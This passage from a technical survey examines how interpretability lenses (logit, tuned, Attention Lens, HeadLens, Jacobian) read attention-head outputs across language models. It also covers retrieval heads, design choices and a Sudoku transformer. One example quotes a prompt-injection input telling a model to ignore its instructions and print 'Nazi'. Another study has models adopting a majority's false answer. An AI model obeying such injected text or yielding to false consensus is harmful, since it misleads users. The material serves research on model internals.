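Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 random features from each layer, using the texts that activated each feature most, the source positions it drew on and its approximate effects on the logits. They judged 97% of the features interpretable in the first layer and 63% in the last. The decline was uneven, with 77% in layer 3 and 97% in layer 4, and the samples were small. Still, they judged features in the first layers interpretable at least as often as those in later layers, which is the reverse of the pattern in the vocabulary scans.

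They also looked at the ten features that each head contributed to most. In layers 0 to 3, these mostly responded to a single token or a pair of neighbouring tokens. In layers 4 to 9, they increasingly responded to grammar and meaning. A first-layer head can therefore be closely tied to a particular token and still have a meaningless list, because the list shows what the head makes more likely next, not the token that activates it.

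Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated roles. This makes any single description of a head less reliable, but it doesn't explain why early heads in particular have poor token lists.

### Early heads that copy

Some early heads may still be readable, because a head that copies a token literally should put that token at the top of its list, even in an early layer. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, whereas those in the middle layers match more loosely. One of the looser heads follows rhyme in poetry. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", since a line break is likely to follow again.

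Luger and colleagues found the induction heads with a score based on attention. In a text where A is followed by B and then A appears again, the score is the average attention from the second A to B. This measures where a head attends but not what it writes. They also analysed the output of the poetry head, using learned features, and found that it turned "the current token is a line break" into "predict a line break". They concluded that the looseness was only in how the head's attention is directed, and that it then copies like a literal induction head.

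If the early induction heads write in the same way, their lists should be readable. This would fit the scans, which found some readable heads even in the early layers. The induction heads can't be in the first layer if they depend on an earlier previous-token head. They may be early compared with the rest of the model but still late enough to write a prediction.

### Learning a translation

A researcher can try to correct for a difference in directions by translating a vector before applying the unembedding. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues does this for the residual stream h after each layer:

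TunedLens(h) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ changes the directions, and the bias b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average. The logit lens is the special case where A_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged and b_ℓ is zero. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate A_ℓ and b_ℓ for each layer to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. However, Belrose and colleagues trained it on whole residual streams, not on single heads.

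Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, trained a lens for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads:

AttentionLens(o) = L_ℓ,h o

Here L_ℓ,h is a learned matrix that converts one head's output directly into token scores. It replaces the unembedding, so each lens has about 38 million parameters. Together, the lenses have about 5.5 billion, more than 30 times as many as the model they interpret. The training target was again the model's final output.

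Sakarvadia and colleagues' examples come from layers 9 and 10, so they don't test whether the method helps with early heads. For a prompt asking the model to correct "The apple are red", the top 50 tokens of L9H8 were almost all common words and punctuation. When the prompt also told the model to ignore its instructions and print "Nazi", the list included "German", "Reich" and "Hitler". This could reflect something the head wrote, but the researchers ran no intervention to check. A year later, according to *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, they had still trained lenses only for GPT-2 small.

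Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, argue that training a lens for each head could hide the head's role by forcing its output to imitate the final prediction. Their alternative, HeadLens, uses a translator of the same kind as the tuned lens and keeps the model's own unembedding:

HeadLens(o) = W_U (A o + b) + c

Here c is the unembedding's bias, if it has one. They applied HeadLens to single heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, while it counted objects such as dots. Heads in layer 1 had the largest average share of colour and shape words among their top ten tokens. In one example, two heads in later layers, L19H23 and L26H26, both had the Chinese word for "three" as their top token.

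The layer-1 result is the best evidence here that translation can make early heads readable. But Che and colleagues don't explain in their main text how they trained the translator. If they trained it like the tuned lens, it also learned to imitate the final prediction, and their objection to Attention Lens would apply to their own method.

### How a trained lens can supply the answer

Suppose a head writes (1, 0) when a prompt is about France and (0, 1) when it is about Japan, and later layers work out the capital. The head's output encodes only the country. But during the lens's training, (1, 0) often appears when the model's final output is "Paris", so the lens learns to turn (1, 0) into "Paris". The head then appears to recall capitals because the lens has learned part of what the later layers do.

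Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this problem when they compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one question, the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward and never had "Mars" as its top token. Another lens, not trained to match the output, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

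#### The bias

A lens can also improve its predictions without using the vector. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, since the tuned lens and the logit lens gave nearly identical distributions once the bias was removed. The bias is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions in these layers gave no information about what the model had computed for a particular text.

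The bias causes an extra problem for single heads. If two heads write o_1 and o_2, then

A (o_1 + o_2) + b = A o_1 + A o_2 + b

The matrix term splits into a separate part for each head, but there is only one bias, and HeadLens adds all of it to every head. Suppose A leaves vectors unchanged, b = (0, 3), u_red = (1, 0) and u_the = (0, 1). A head that writes (1, 0) gives "red" a score of 1, but the bias gives "the" a score of 3, so "the" is the top token, as it would be for a head that writes nothing.

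A bias could also contribute to the colour and shape words in layer 1, because it favours the same tokens for every head that uses it. A bias learned from ordinary text would probably favour common words, but one learned from pictures of coloured shapes might favour colour names. Removing the bias would be an easy way to check, but the main text of *Counting Circuits* doesn't report such a test.

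Attention Lens has no separate bias term, but its learned matrix can still have the effect of one. If a head's output always contains the same component, the matrix can turn that component into the model's most common predictions. This may be why the list for the grammar prompt was full of words such as "and", "of" and "the".

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues avoid training on the final output. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream affects the final state:

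J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

JLens(h) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h)

The derivative is a matrix in which each entry shows how much one number in the final state at position t′ changes when one number in the state at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. The average covers many prompts and all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, so it includes effects that reach later tokens through attention, which a direct reading of a head's output misses. Averaging also reduces the influence of how a concept is used in any one prompt. MicroLens used the same matrices to find its averaged directions.

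The J-lens has no bias term and isn't optimized to predict the right token. Gurnee and colleagues built it from 1,000 prompts, but it outperformed the other lenses in their tests with as few as 10. They tested it on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known word that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. It recovered that word more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all six.

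Interventions gave similar results. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for that word. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, so a lens that closely matches the final output is not necessarily the best guide to what the model is using.

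#### Where it still fails

Even the J-lens gave noisy lists in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the three lenses almost never agreed on a top token. It helped most between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, where the logit lens still produced mostly fragments. In the Mars example, the logit lens gave tokens such as "vah" and "valea" at these depths.

The experiments with Gemma suggest one reason. Zahedi and colleagues tried to change the word in antonym and translation prompts. Swapping J-lens directions worked at most 1% of the time, but copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word worked 80–88% of the time, so the state did contain the word. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own positions, and it ranked words with more dictionary meanings lower.

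They think averaging causes this. A country's name has similar effects in most contexts, so the average preserves them. A word like "flat", with 24 listed senses, leads to different outputs in different contexts, and the average blurs these together in the layers before the model settles on a meaning, around layer 16. If early heads write about words whose meaning is still unclear, the J-lens will blur their outputs in the same way.

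Even where the J-lens works well, a few tokens can describe only a small part of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state with up to about 25 J-lens directions and found that these never accounted for more than 10% of its variance. That small part can still strongly affect the model's output. When they asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, swapping the J-lens part of a concept put the new answer among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the concept, adjusted to the same size.

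These experiments used the residual stream, but the formula would also work for single heads. Apart from the norm's scale, the output of J_ℓ can be split between heads with no bias term left over. A head's output also passes through the MLP in its own layer, so the matrix would have to start just after attention rather than at the end of the layer.

| Lens | Formula | How researchers get the map | Use on single heads |
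|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ) | Train it to match the final output | Not in the original work |
| Attention Lens | L_ℓ,h o | Train it to match the final output | Trained and applied, with examples from layers 9 and 10 |
| HeadLens | W_U (A o + b) + c | Learn a tuned-lens-style translator | Applied, including to layer 1 |
| J-lens | W_U norm(J_ℓ h) | Average the effects of small changes | Not in the experiments described here |

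### Controls for a trained lens

A list can contain the expected word only because the lens tends to return words of that kind. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, controlled for this when they studied models that adopt a majority's false answer. For example, a model might first complete a statement about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, and then other speakers all insist on Rome. Ni and Zou tested whether the model's state still contained Spain, which nobody had mentioned, when it answered "Rome".

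A hit meant that the country was among the top 100 tokens. The score was the hit rate minus the rate for an unrelated country, so a lens that listed many countries for every geography question would get no credit. In Qwen3.5-4B, the J-lens scored 0.85 and the logit lens 0.06. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the J-lens scored only 0.03, so its advantage doesn't hold equally for all models. The layers for each model were chosen before its test data was collected, and all were in the upper half of the model, so the early layers remain untested.

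Interventions can test whether a lens relies on the same information as the model. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output, then removed them from the model's states. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model too. Sakarvadia and colleagues proposed the same test for Attention Lens as future work.

A simple first check for a single head would be to give the lens the head's average output, or its output from an unrelated prompt. If the same tokens appear, they probably come from the lens or from a constant part of the head's output. This would detect the problem with the bias, but not the lens that turns France into Paris, because the head's vector changes with the country.

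To catch that error, a researcher could leave some countries out of the lens's training data. If the head writes capitals in its own directions, a translation learned from the other countries should still work for the missing ones, whereas a lens that has memorised which capital goes with which country should fail. The test only works with a lens that keeps the model's unembedding, as the tuned lens and HeadLens do. Attention Lens learns separate weights for every token, so it could fail on a new capital even if the head had written it.

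## How much does the pattern differ between models?

In every language model that researchers have scanned, readable heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Models differ more in how tightly those heads cluster, how many there are, and how well the plain unembedding works on them. Design choices such as the vocabulary or the placement of normalization layers probably explain some of these differences. But few experiments isolate a single choice, because models from different families differ in many ways at once.

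### Heads that retrieve an answer by meaning

The whole-model scans cover no model newer than Llama-3.1. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (July 2026), Gema, Alex and Minervini scored every head in six newer models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They hid a short passage in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by understanding the passage. For example, the passage might link Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. A head could then attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki".

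An older method would miss such a head. It gives a head credit when the passage token that the head attends to most is also the token the model outputs. The best head in one model scored 0.97 on questions that only needed copying, but 0.03 on questions like the one about Paris.

The new score, LOCOS, uses what the head writes. It starts from the source split, the share φ_j = α_j (u_y · W_O v_j) that position j contributes to the logit of the correct token y. It then subtracts what the head writes from the rest of the text:

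score = Σ_(j in passage) φ_j − n / (N − n) × Σ_(j elsewhere) φ_j

Here n is the number of tokens in the passage and N is the number in the whole text. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the passage's length. The final score is an average over the answer tokens that the model gets right.

In a made-up example, a head reads a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token text. The passage adds 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, or an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. An ordinary logit share would be 63, mostly from text unrelated to the question. The subtraction also cancels the contribution of a head that raises the answer's logit equally wherever it attends.

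#### Disabling the highest-scoring heads

Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing the queries of the top heads with averages, so those heads could no longer use the current token to choose where to attend. They then scored answers to 800 new questions with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

Qwen3-8B normally scored 0.401. Disabling its top five heads lowered this to 0.321, and disabling the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the older method lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. Four of the other five models also fell close to zero with 50 heads disabled, and Qwen3-32B fell to 0.077.

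Disabling the same heads had much less effect on recalling well-known facts and on simple arithmetic, so it didn't impair the models generally. But in five of the six models, it also made it harder to copy an answer word for word, so the heads matter for more than questions about meaning.

Choosing heads because they raise an answer's logit and then showing that the answer disappears without them risks circularity. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which hardly changed the results. They describe these as heads that raise the answer's logit mainly from elsewhere in the text. This control is less conclusive than it looks, because a head that lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the passage also gets a negative score, and disabling such a suppression head wouldn't be expected to harm retrieval.

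#### Where the heads are in each model

In these models, small groups of heads share keys and values. The table gives the layers of the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. The last column compares LOCOS with a control that ignores what heads write.

| Model | Layers | Top ten groups | Depth | Damage compared with the attention-only control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29–34 | 81–94% | Greater |
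| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 30–38 | 75–95% | Similar |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 54–62 | 84–97% | Greater |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0–47 | 0–98% | Greater |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 41–53 | 66–85% | Smaller when many heads are disabled |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64 | 27–57 | 42–89% | Similar |

The top groups are in the last quarter of the layers in all three Qwen3 models and in the last third in Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1-32B have much wider ranges, but a range shows only the two extremes. In Gemma-3-12B, the ten highest-scoring single heads were at layers such as 0, 35, 41 and 47, so a few heads in the first layer make the range look wider than the typical spread.

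Gema and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on the model family. But the two Gemma-3 models differ more from each other than the larger one does from Qwen3, so a family's shared design probably doesn't fully explain the differences. The pattern also depends on the measure used. When the researchers mapped heads with the older attention-based score, the top groups covered a wider range of layers.

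#### A control that uses only attention

To find out whether it helps to know what a head writes, Gema and colleagues replaced φ_j with the attention weight α_j and left the rest of the formula unchanged. With 50 heads disabled, the control left Qwen3-8B at 0.148, compared with 0.000 for LOCOS. Qwen3-32B scored 0.346 with the control and 0.077 with LOCOS.

On Gemma-3-27B, the result reversed. Disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered the score to 0.118, while disabling 20 chosen by LOCOS lowered it only to 0.369. Overall, using information about what heads write made the method more reliable, but it didn't improve the choice of heads in every model.

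The intervention may slightly favour the control because it changes where a head attends but not its output weights. But this can't explain why only one of the six models reversed.

#### Are the late layers an artefact?

LOCOS measures only a head's direct contribution, which could favour late heads because fewer layers remain to change their output. Gema and colleagues checked this on Gemma-3-27B by passing each head's output through a tuned lens, a learned map that corrects for differences in direction between layers. The lens's bias can distort ordinary token lists, but here it adds the same amount at every position, so it cancels in the subtraction.

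The high scores stayed in about layers 35 to 60. Two heads in layer 11 also ranked among the top heads, which suggests that the direct score had underrated them. If many early heads had written the answer in directions that a matrix could translate, the high scores should have shifted more towards the early layers.

The lens only partly explained the reversal on Gemma-3-27B, and Gema and colleagues don't have a full explanation. The translated scores nearly caught up with the attention-only control when many heads were disabled, but when few were disabled, choosing them by the original LOCOS scores did more damage than choosing them by either alternative.

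For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they also used patching, which includes the effects of later layers. They ran each model once with the passage and once with the passage missing or scrambled. Then they copied one head's activation from the first run into the second and measured how much the correct answer's score rose relative to that of the highest-scoring alternative.

The ten most effective heads were in layers 22–35 of Qwen3-8B and 35–45 of Gemma-3-12B. Important heads are therefore mostly late by both methods, but the two methods' top tens shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

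Patching didn't pick out the first-layer heads of Gemma-3-12B. Later layers may cancel what those heads write. Gema and colleagues also suggest that other heads may compensate for any single head. This second explanation fits less well, because the test added one head's activation to a run that lacked the passage. Redundant heads would hide the effect of removing a head, but not necessarily the effect of adding one.

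#### Results on other tasks

The same heads also mattered for tasks that Gema and colleagues hadn't used to choose them. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on them from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, where the model has to follow objects as characters move them, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20.

The other families gave less consistent results. In both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B, heads chosen by the older copying method mattered more for MuSiQue than the LOCOS heads did. On BABILong, disabling the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in all six models, while disabling the heads chosen by the older method slightly improved results in three, including Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

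### Families where the plain logit lens fails

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2, the first model family people tried it on, but Belrose and colleagues found that it gives poor readings in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, three families of open models from 2021 and 2022. On an example text, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even in a version of the lens that kept the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the token the model had just read.

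"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured whether the logit lens favours certain tokens regardless of the text. It compared the lens's average prediction over many texts with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about four to five bits in most layers. By comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

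One possible cause is that later layers always add roughly the same vector. Suppose the state in a middle layer is (1, 5) and the later layers always add (0, −5). With u_Paris = (1, 0) and u_of = (0, 1), the final state gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "of" a score of 0. The logit lens skips the later layers, so it gives "of" a score of 5 and ranks it first. It would make a similar mistake on every text, even though the state already contains the information needed to predict "Paris".

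The tuned lens had much less of this bias and predicted the final output better in these families. The middle layers therefore contained information about the next token that the plain lens did not show.

However, Belrose and colleagues tested whole residual streams, and single heads may not have the same problems. The constant vector in the example comes from later layers, so it isn't part of an earlier head's output. The embedding, which may be why the lens sometimes returns the input token, is also separate from the head's output. A model can therefore have readable heads even if the logit lens works poorly on its residual stream. But if the middle layers use different directions from the unembedding, head outputs would be harder to read too.

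#### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Models in the same family can differ much less when one is a fine-tuned version of another. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They used Vicuna's own unembedding but left the learned translations unchanged.

On conversations, the lens trained on the base model did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. On general text, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of the Vicuna-trained lens. Fine-tuning therefore changed the relevant directions little in this case. A scan of a base model's heads could plausibly apply to its chat version too, but the experiment didn't test heads.

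### How many heads write the same relation

The number of heads involved in the same word relation can also differ greatly between models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* applied MAPS, its weight-based test for word relations, to six models. The table gives the number of heads that passed for each of four relations.

| Model | Country to capital | Name copying | Adjective to comparative | Word to first letter |
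|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 60 | 71 | 45 | 4 |
| Phi-2 | 17 | 25 | 47 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26 | 27 | 27 | 13 |
| Pythia 12B | 31 | 23 | 28 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26 | 14 | 25 | 19 |

In GPT-2 xl, 60 of the 1,200 heads (5%) write capitals, compared with 26 of 5,120 (about 0.5%) in Llama-3.1 70B. GPT-2 xl has the fewest heads for first letters, so the difference isn't just that it has more readable heads.

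Elhelo and Geva conclude from four models that different models implement relations to similar degrees, since the best heads for a relation get similar scores. They left out Llama-3.1 8B, whose best capital head gets only 49% of the pairs right, compared with 87% in Llama-3.1 70B and 97% in Pythia 12B. So when a model has fewer heads for a relation, those heads aren't always better at it.

Smaller models also tend to combine different kinds of relation in the same head. Of the heads that passed at least one test, 38% in GPT-2 xl covered more than one category, such as knowledge and grammar. The share was 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Llama-3.1 8B is an exception, with the same 11% as the much larger 70B model. Elhelo and Geva suggest that its grouped attention may be the reason.

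### Design choices that could change the pattern

A design choice can change what a head writes, or only the calculation needed to read the head correctly. Both effects change the token list, so they are easy to confuse.

#### Shared or separate embedding and unembedding

Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so u_t = e_t. Others learn two separate matrices. A token-to-token table built with embeddings on both sides is therefore correct for GPT-2 but wrong for models with separate matrices.

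Suppose a head's OV matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and e_Mary = (1, 0). In a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, u_Mary is also (1, 0), so attending to "Mary" gives "Mary" a score of 1 and the head appears to copy. If a model with separate matrices has u_Mary = (0, 1), the same head gives "Mary" a score of 0. To copy the name in that model, the head's OV matrix would have to map (1, 0) to (0, 1).

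Sharing one matrix between the embedding and unembedding could make early heads easier to read, because even a head that passed an embedding along unchanged would produce a recognisable token. But sharing isn't enough by itself, since GPT-2 xl has a shared matrix and its early heads still scored lower than its middle and upper heads. The logit lens also works well on GPT-2, so sharing doesn't necessarily make the lens return the input token.

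#### Grouped-query attention

In standard attention, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory. The Llama-3.1 models and all six models in the LOCOS experiments use grouped-query attention.

In grouped-query attention, every head in a group gets the same value vector from a given position, but each has its own query and its own slice of W_O. The heads can therefore attend to different positions and write different tokens. To compute one head's logit share, the researcher has to combine the group's value vectors with that head's slice of W_O.

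For example, suppose two heads share the value vector (1, 0) for "France", and u_Paris = (0, 1). If the first head's output slice turns this vector into (0, 3) and the second's turns it into (0, −3), then attending to "France" raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 through the first head and lowers it by 3 through the second.

Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group in Llama-3.1 often implemented the same relation, or one promoted the targets that another suppressed. They describe this as a side effect of grouping, which is plausible because a value vector that contains a country's capital is available to the whole group. But they didn't compare the model with a version trained without grouping, so the result doesn't establish that grouping is the cause.

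A weaker test that needs no new training would be to check whether heads in the same group share more relations than heads from different groups in the same layer do. That would at least rule out depth as the explanation.

#### Norms around attention

The usual decomposition assumes that a layer adds its heads' outputs directly to the residual stream. A model can instead normalise the combined attention output first. With RMSNorm, the layer then adds

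g ⊙ (o_1 + o_2 + … + o_H) / s_attn

where g is the learned gain, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and s_attn is the root mean square of the combined output. If we hold s_attn fixed, the sum still splits into one part for each head. But a head's logit share becomes

u_t · (g ⊙ o_h) / (s_attn × s)

with s the scale of the final norm as before. The gain can change which tokens rank first. The extra scale can't change the order within one head's list, but it can change comparisons between layers, because each layer has its own s_attn.

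Suppose a head in layer 0 has a raw score of 50 for the answer, and its layer's norm divides by 100. A head in layer 30 has a raw score of 5, and its layer's norm divides by 2. Ignoring the gain, the first head adds 0.5 to the residual stream's score for the answer and the second adds 2.5, so comparing raw scores would rank the heads in the wrong order.

The LOCOS formula has no term for a norm of this kind, so in a model that has one, the score could greatly overrate heads in layers whose combined output is large before the norm. This would be worth checking for the first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B, since patching didn't find them important. Gema and colleagues discuss only the norm that Gemma-3 applies to queries and keys, which affects where a head attends but not its value vectors or output weights.

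Older transformer designs normalise the running sum itself after each addition. Every later norm rescales what an early head wrote, so the final state is not a plain sum of outputs. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens mainly for models that normalise the input to each layer, a design that was far more common by 2023.

#### Attention and MLP in parallel

In many models, the MLP in a layer reads the residual stream after the heads in that layer have written to it:

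x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

In a parallel design, both read the same starting state:

x″ = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x)

These formulas omit norms for simplicity. A head's logit share has the same formula in both designs, but it leaves out a different amount of the head's influence in each, because in a parallel design the MLP in the same layer doesn't receive the head's output.

In a parallel model, a last-layer head can affect the output only directly, apart from its effect on the final norm's scale, whereas in a sequential model the last MLP can still strengthen or reverse what the head wrote. Direct logit attribution should therefore be more accurate for last-layer heads in parallel models. The difference is probably smaller in earlier layers, where many later components can change the effect of a head's output in both kinds of model.

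The parallel design may be a reason for differences between model families. However, none of the experiments on heads described so far compares two models that differ only in this design, so there is no direct evidence that it changes which heads are readable.

#### Vocabulary size

A larger vocabulary usually has more versions of the same word. Elhelo and Geva list 13 single tokens for "water" in Llama-3.1, including versions with different capitalization or punctuation and translations into German, French and Spanish. GPT-2 and Pythia each have five.

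The top ten tokens of a Llama head that promotes "water" could all be versions of that word, while a GPT-2 head's top ten could also include "river" or "drink". Llama's larger vocabulary might therefore make a repeated word easier to notice but push related words further down the list. This is why Elhelo and Geva counted more of the top tokens in the Llama models than in the others.

The vocabulary also determines which relations researchers can test. Elhelo and Geva needed pairs in which both words are single tokens, and they dropped any relation with 30 pairs or fewer. Only the Llama vocabulary had enough pairs for translation into French and Spanish. The results show no translation heads for GPT-2 xl and Pythia because those models weren't tested for them, so they may still have some.

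The numbers in the table of relations could reflect vocabulary size, grouped attention, training data or a combination of these. The two Llama models differ from the others in all three respects, so comparing them with GPT-2 or Pythia can't separate the causes.

### Models that also read images

A vision-language model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers connect it to an image encoder and train it further on tasks such as describing pictures. If the pattern depended entirely on text, this extra training might disrupt it.

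Basile and colleagues tested Head Pursuit, their method of rebuilding head outputs from a few unembedding vectors, on both kinds of model and found heads in each that specialise in particular groups of words. They could strengthen or weaken a concept in the model's output by changing as few as 1% of the heads, including in image classification and captioning. In one illustration, strengthening the heads for colours adds colour words to a picture's caption, and reversing them removes those words.

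They also used the method on a less clearly defined topic, offensive language, in Mistral-7B. They collected toxic words from the model's own answers, found the heads whose outputs those words best explained, and reversed those heads. The table shows the number of toxic answers as a fraction of the unmodified model's number, for two sets of prompts that tend to provoke such answers.

| Heads reversed | Chosen by | RealToxicityPrompts | Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity |
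|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Head Pursuit | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 8 | Average logit | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 32 | Head Pursuit | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 32 | Average logit | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 32 | Random choice | 1.13 | 0.95 |

Head Pursuit worked better with 32 heads than choosing the heads that gave toxic words the highest average logits, but neither method was consistently better with eight. Both methods use the same unembedding matrix, so the results can depend on how researchers combine the scores as well as on which model they study.

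Evidence that doesn't use the unembedding also points to the later layers. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* covers ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. The researchers blocked image information from flowing through many different groups of heads, then fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's logit from which heads were blocked.

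Heads in the middle and late layers contributed most. In every model, the fit explained at least 77% of the variation in the logit on average, so the estimates were fairly accurate. The result concerns how much heads matter for naming the object in a picture, not whether their token lists form a pattern. But it shows that important heads are concentrated in later layers even when the measure doesn't read head outputs as tokens.

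The effect was also spread over many heads. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking any single head accounted for no more than 5% of the change in the logit. Larger models tended to have more heads that could supply the same image information. A search for one clearly responsible head could therefore work in a small model and fail in a larger one from the same family.

### A model whose vocabulary is Sudoku moves

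Depth may matter less when the vocabulary matches what the model needs to compute. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Apart from a few markers, its vocabulary consists of 729 moves, one for each combination of a cell and a digit. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

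Many of the model's middle-layer heads attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow read the outputs of these heads through the unembedding. If a digit was already in the column a head was checking, the head lowered the logits of all moves that would put that digit there again. If the digit was missing, the head raised those logits. Heads for rows and boxes did the same.

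To test this, they replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages at the marker that ends the list of clues, then measured the logits of illegal moves, which repeat a digit in a row, column or box. Layer and head numbers in the table start at zero, so L3H5 is L4H6 in the paper.

| Head | Depth | Region it checks | Change for illegal moves there | Change for illegal moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
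| L3H5 | 38% | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L4H7 | 50% | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L5H2 | 63% | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Without a head's usual output, illegal moves became more likely in the region that head checks but slightly less likely in a comparable region. The token readings therefore matched the heads' effect on the model's scores. Both the top and bottom of the token ranking are informative here, because the head uses the same rule to raise the scores of some moves and lower the scores of others.

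The vocabulary helps explain why these heads are so easy to read. "There is already a 5 in row 3" is an intermediate fact, but it bears directly on the output because it rules out nine specific moves. The unembedding vectors reflect these relationships. Vectors for moves that share a digit and row have a cosine similarity of 0.2, rising to 0.37 if the moves also share a box, while vectors for unrelated moves are nearly orthogonal. A head can therefore lower the logits of several related moves by writing in one direction.

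An ordinary language model often has to represent information that doesn't correspond as directly to its next token. Information that the previous word was "Ada" may help a later head find the right surname, but it doesn't make a fixed set of words more or less likely. This alone could make the same kind of middle-layer head readable in the Sudoku model and unreadable in a language model.

Depth still matters in the Sudoku model. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained simple linear classifiers to detect which digits were already in each row, column and box. Classifiers trained on the state after any of the first three layers failed on later layers, but those trained on the state after any of layers four to seven worked almost perfectly across all four. The early layers therefore represent this information differently from the later ones, even though the model's vocabulary is so close to the task.

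The last MLP, unlike the heads, also affects which cell the model fills next. In 98.8% of cases where only one digit fits a cell, the correct digit already has the highest score within that cell before the MLP acts. In the MLP, 91 neurons then detect such cells and raise all nine moves for the cell by about 3 logits. This makes the model fill that cell next without changing which digit leads. The heads' token lists would therefore show which digit belongs in a cell but not when the model fills it.

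The experiment covers one small model and one game, and Kniazev and Fijalkow intervened on only three heads. They also didn't report what share of heads is readable in each layer. The result is good evidence that middle-layer heads can write directly in terms of the vocabulary, but it can't show how much of the difference between language models comes from their vocabularies.

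## Does a readable signal show what the head does to the prediction?

A readable signal often shows what a head does to the prediction near the end of a model, but it is much less reliable in the middle. A token list describes what the head's output adds directly to the logits. Later layers can erase that output, make up for it when it is missing, or use it for something the list doesn't show. In all of these cases, the head's direct contribution to the logits differs from the effect of removing the head.

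### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both effects by intervention. To measure the total effect, they replace a component's output, let everything after it respond, and record the change in the logit. To measure the direct effect, they replace the output but hold every other component at its original value. If the final norm's scale s is also fixed, replacing a head's output o with o′ directly changes the logit of token t by

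u_t · (o′ − o) / s

Replacing a head's output with zero has a direct effect equal to the head's logit share with the sign reversed. Direct logit attribution therefore gives this direct effect without an experiment, but measuring the total effect requires running the model again. A head has no direct effect on a prediction at a later position, because its output can only reach that position through another attention head.

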